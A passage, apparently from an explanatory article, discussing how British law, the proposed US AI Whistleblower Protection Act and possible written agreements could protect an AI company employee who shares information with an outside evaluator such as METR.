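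British law could help someone in Korbak's position more if they worked under a British contract. It treats some disclosures to outsiders as disclosures to the employer if the employer authorised the procedure for making them. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's arrangement with METR qualified, and the employee would still need to have disclosed a danger or wrongdoing, not just ordinary technical information.

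In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill aims to make it safer to report concerns to the federal government, so it might not protect conversations with METR either.

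Lawmakers could extend protection to employees who communicate in good faith with an evaluator their company appointed. Companies would still need to keep some information secret, such as flaws in their containment that an attacker could exploit. A written agreement could list what employees may share and require the company to raise any objection promptly. Korbak would then have known the limits before he spoke to METR, and OpenAI would have had to identify the rule he broke.
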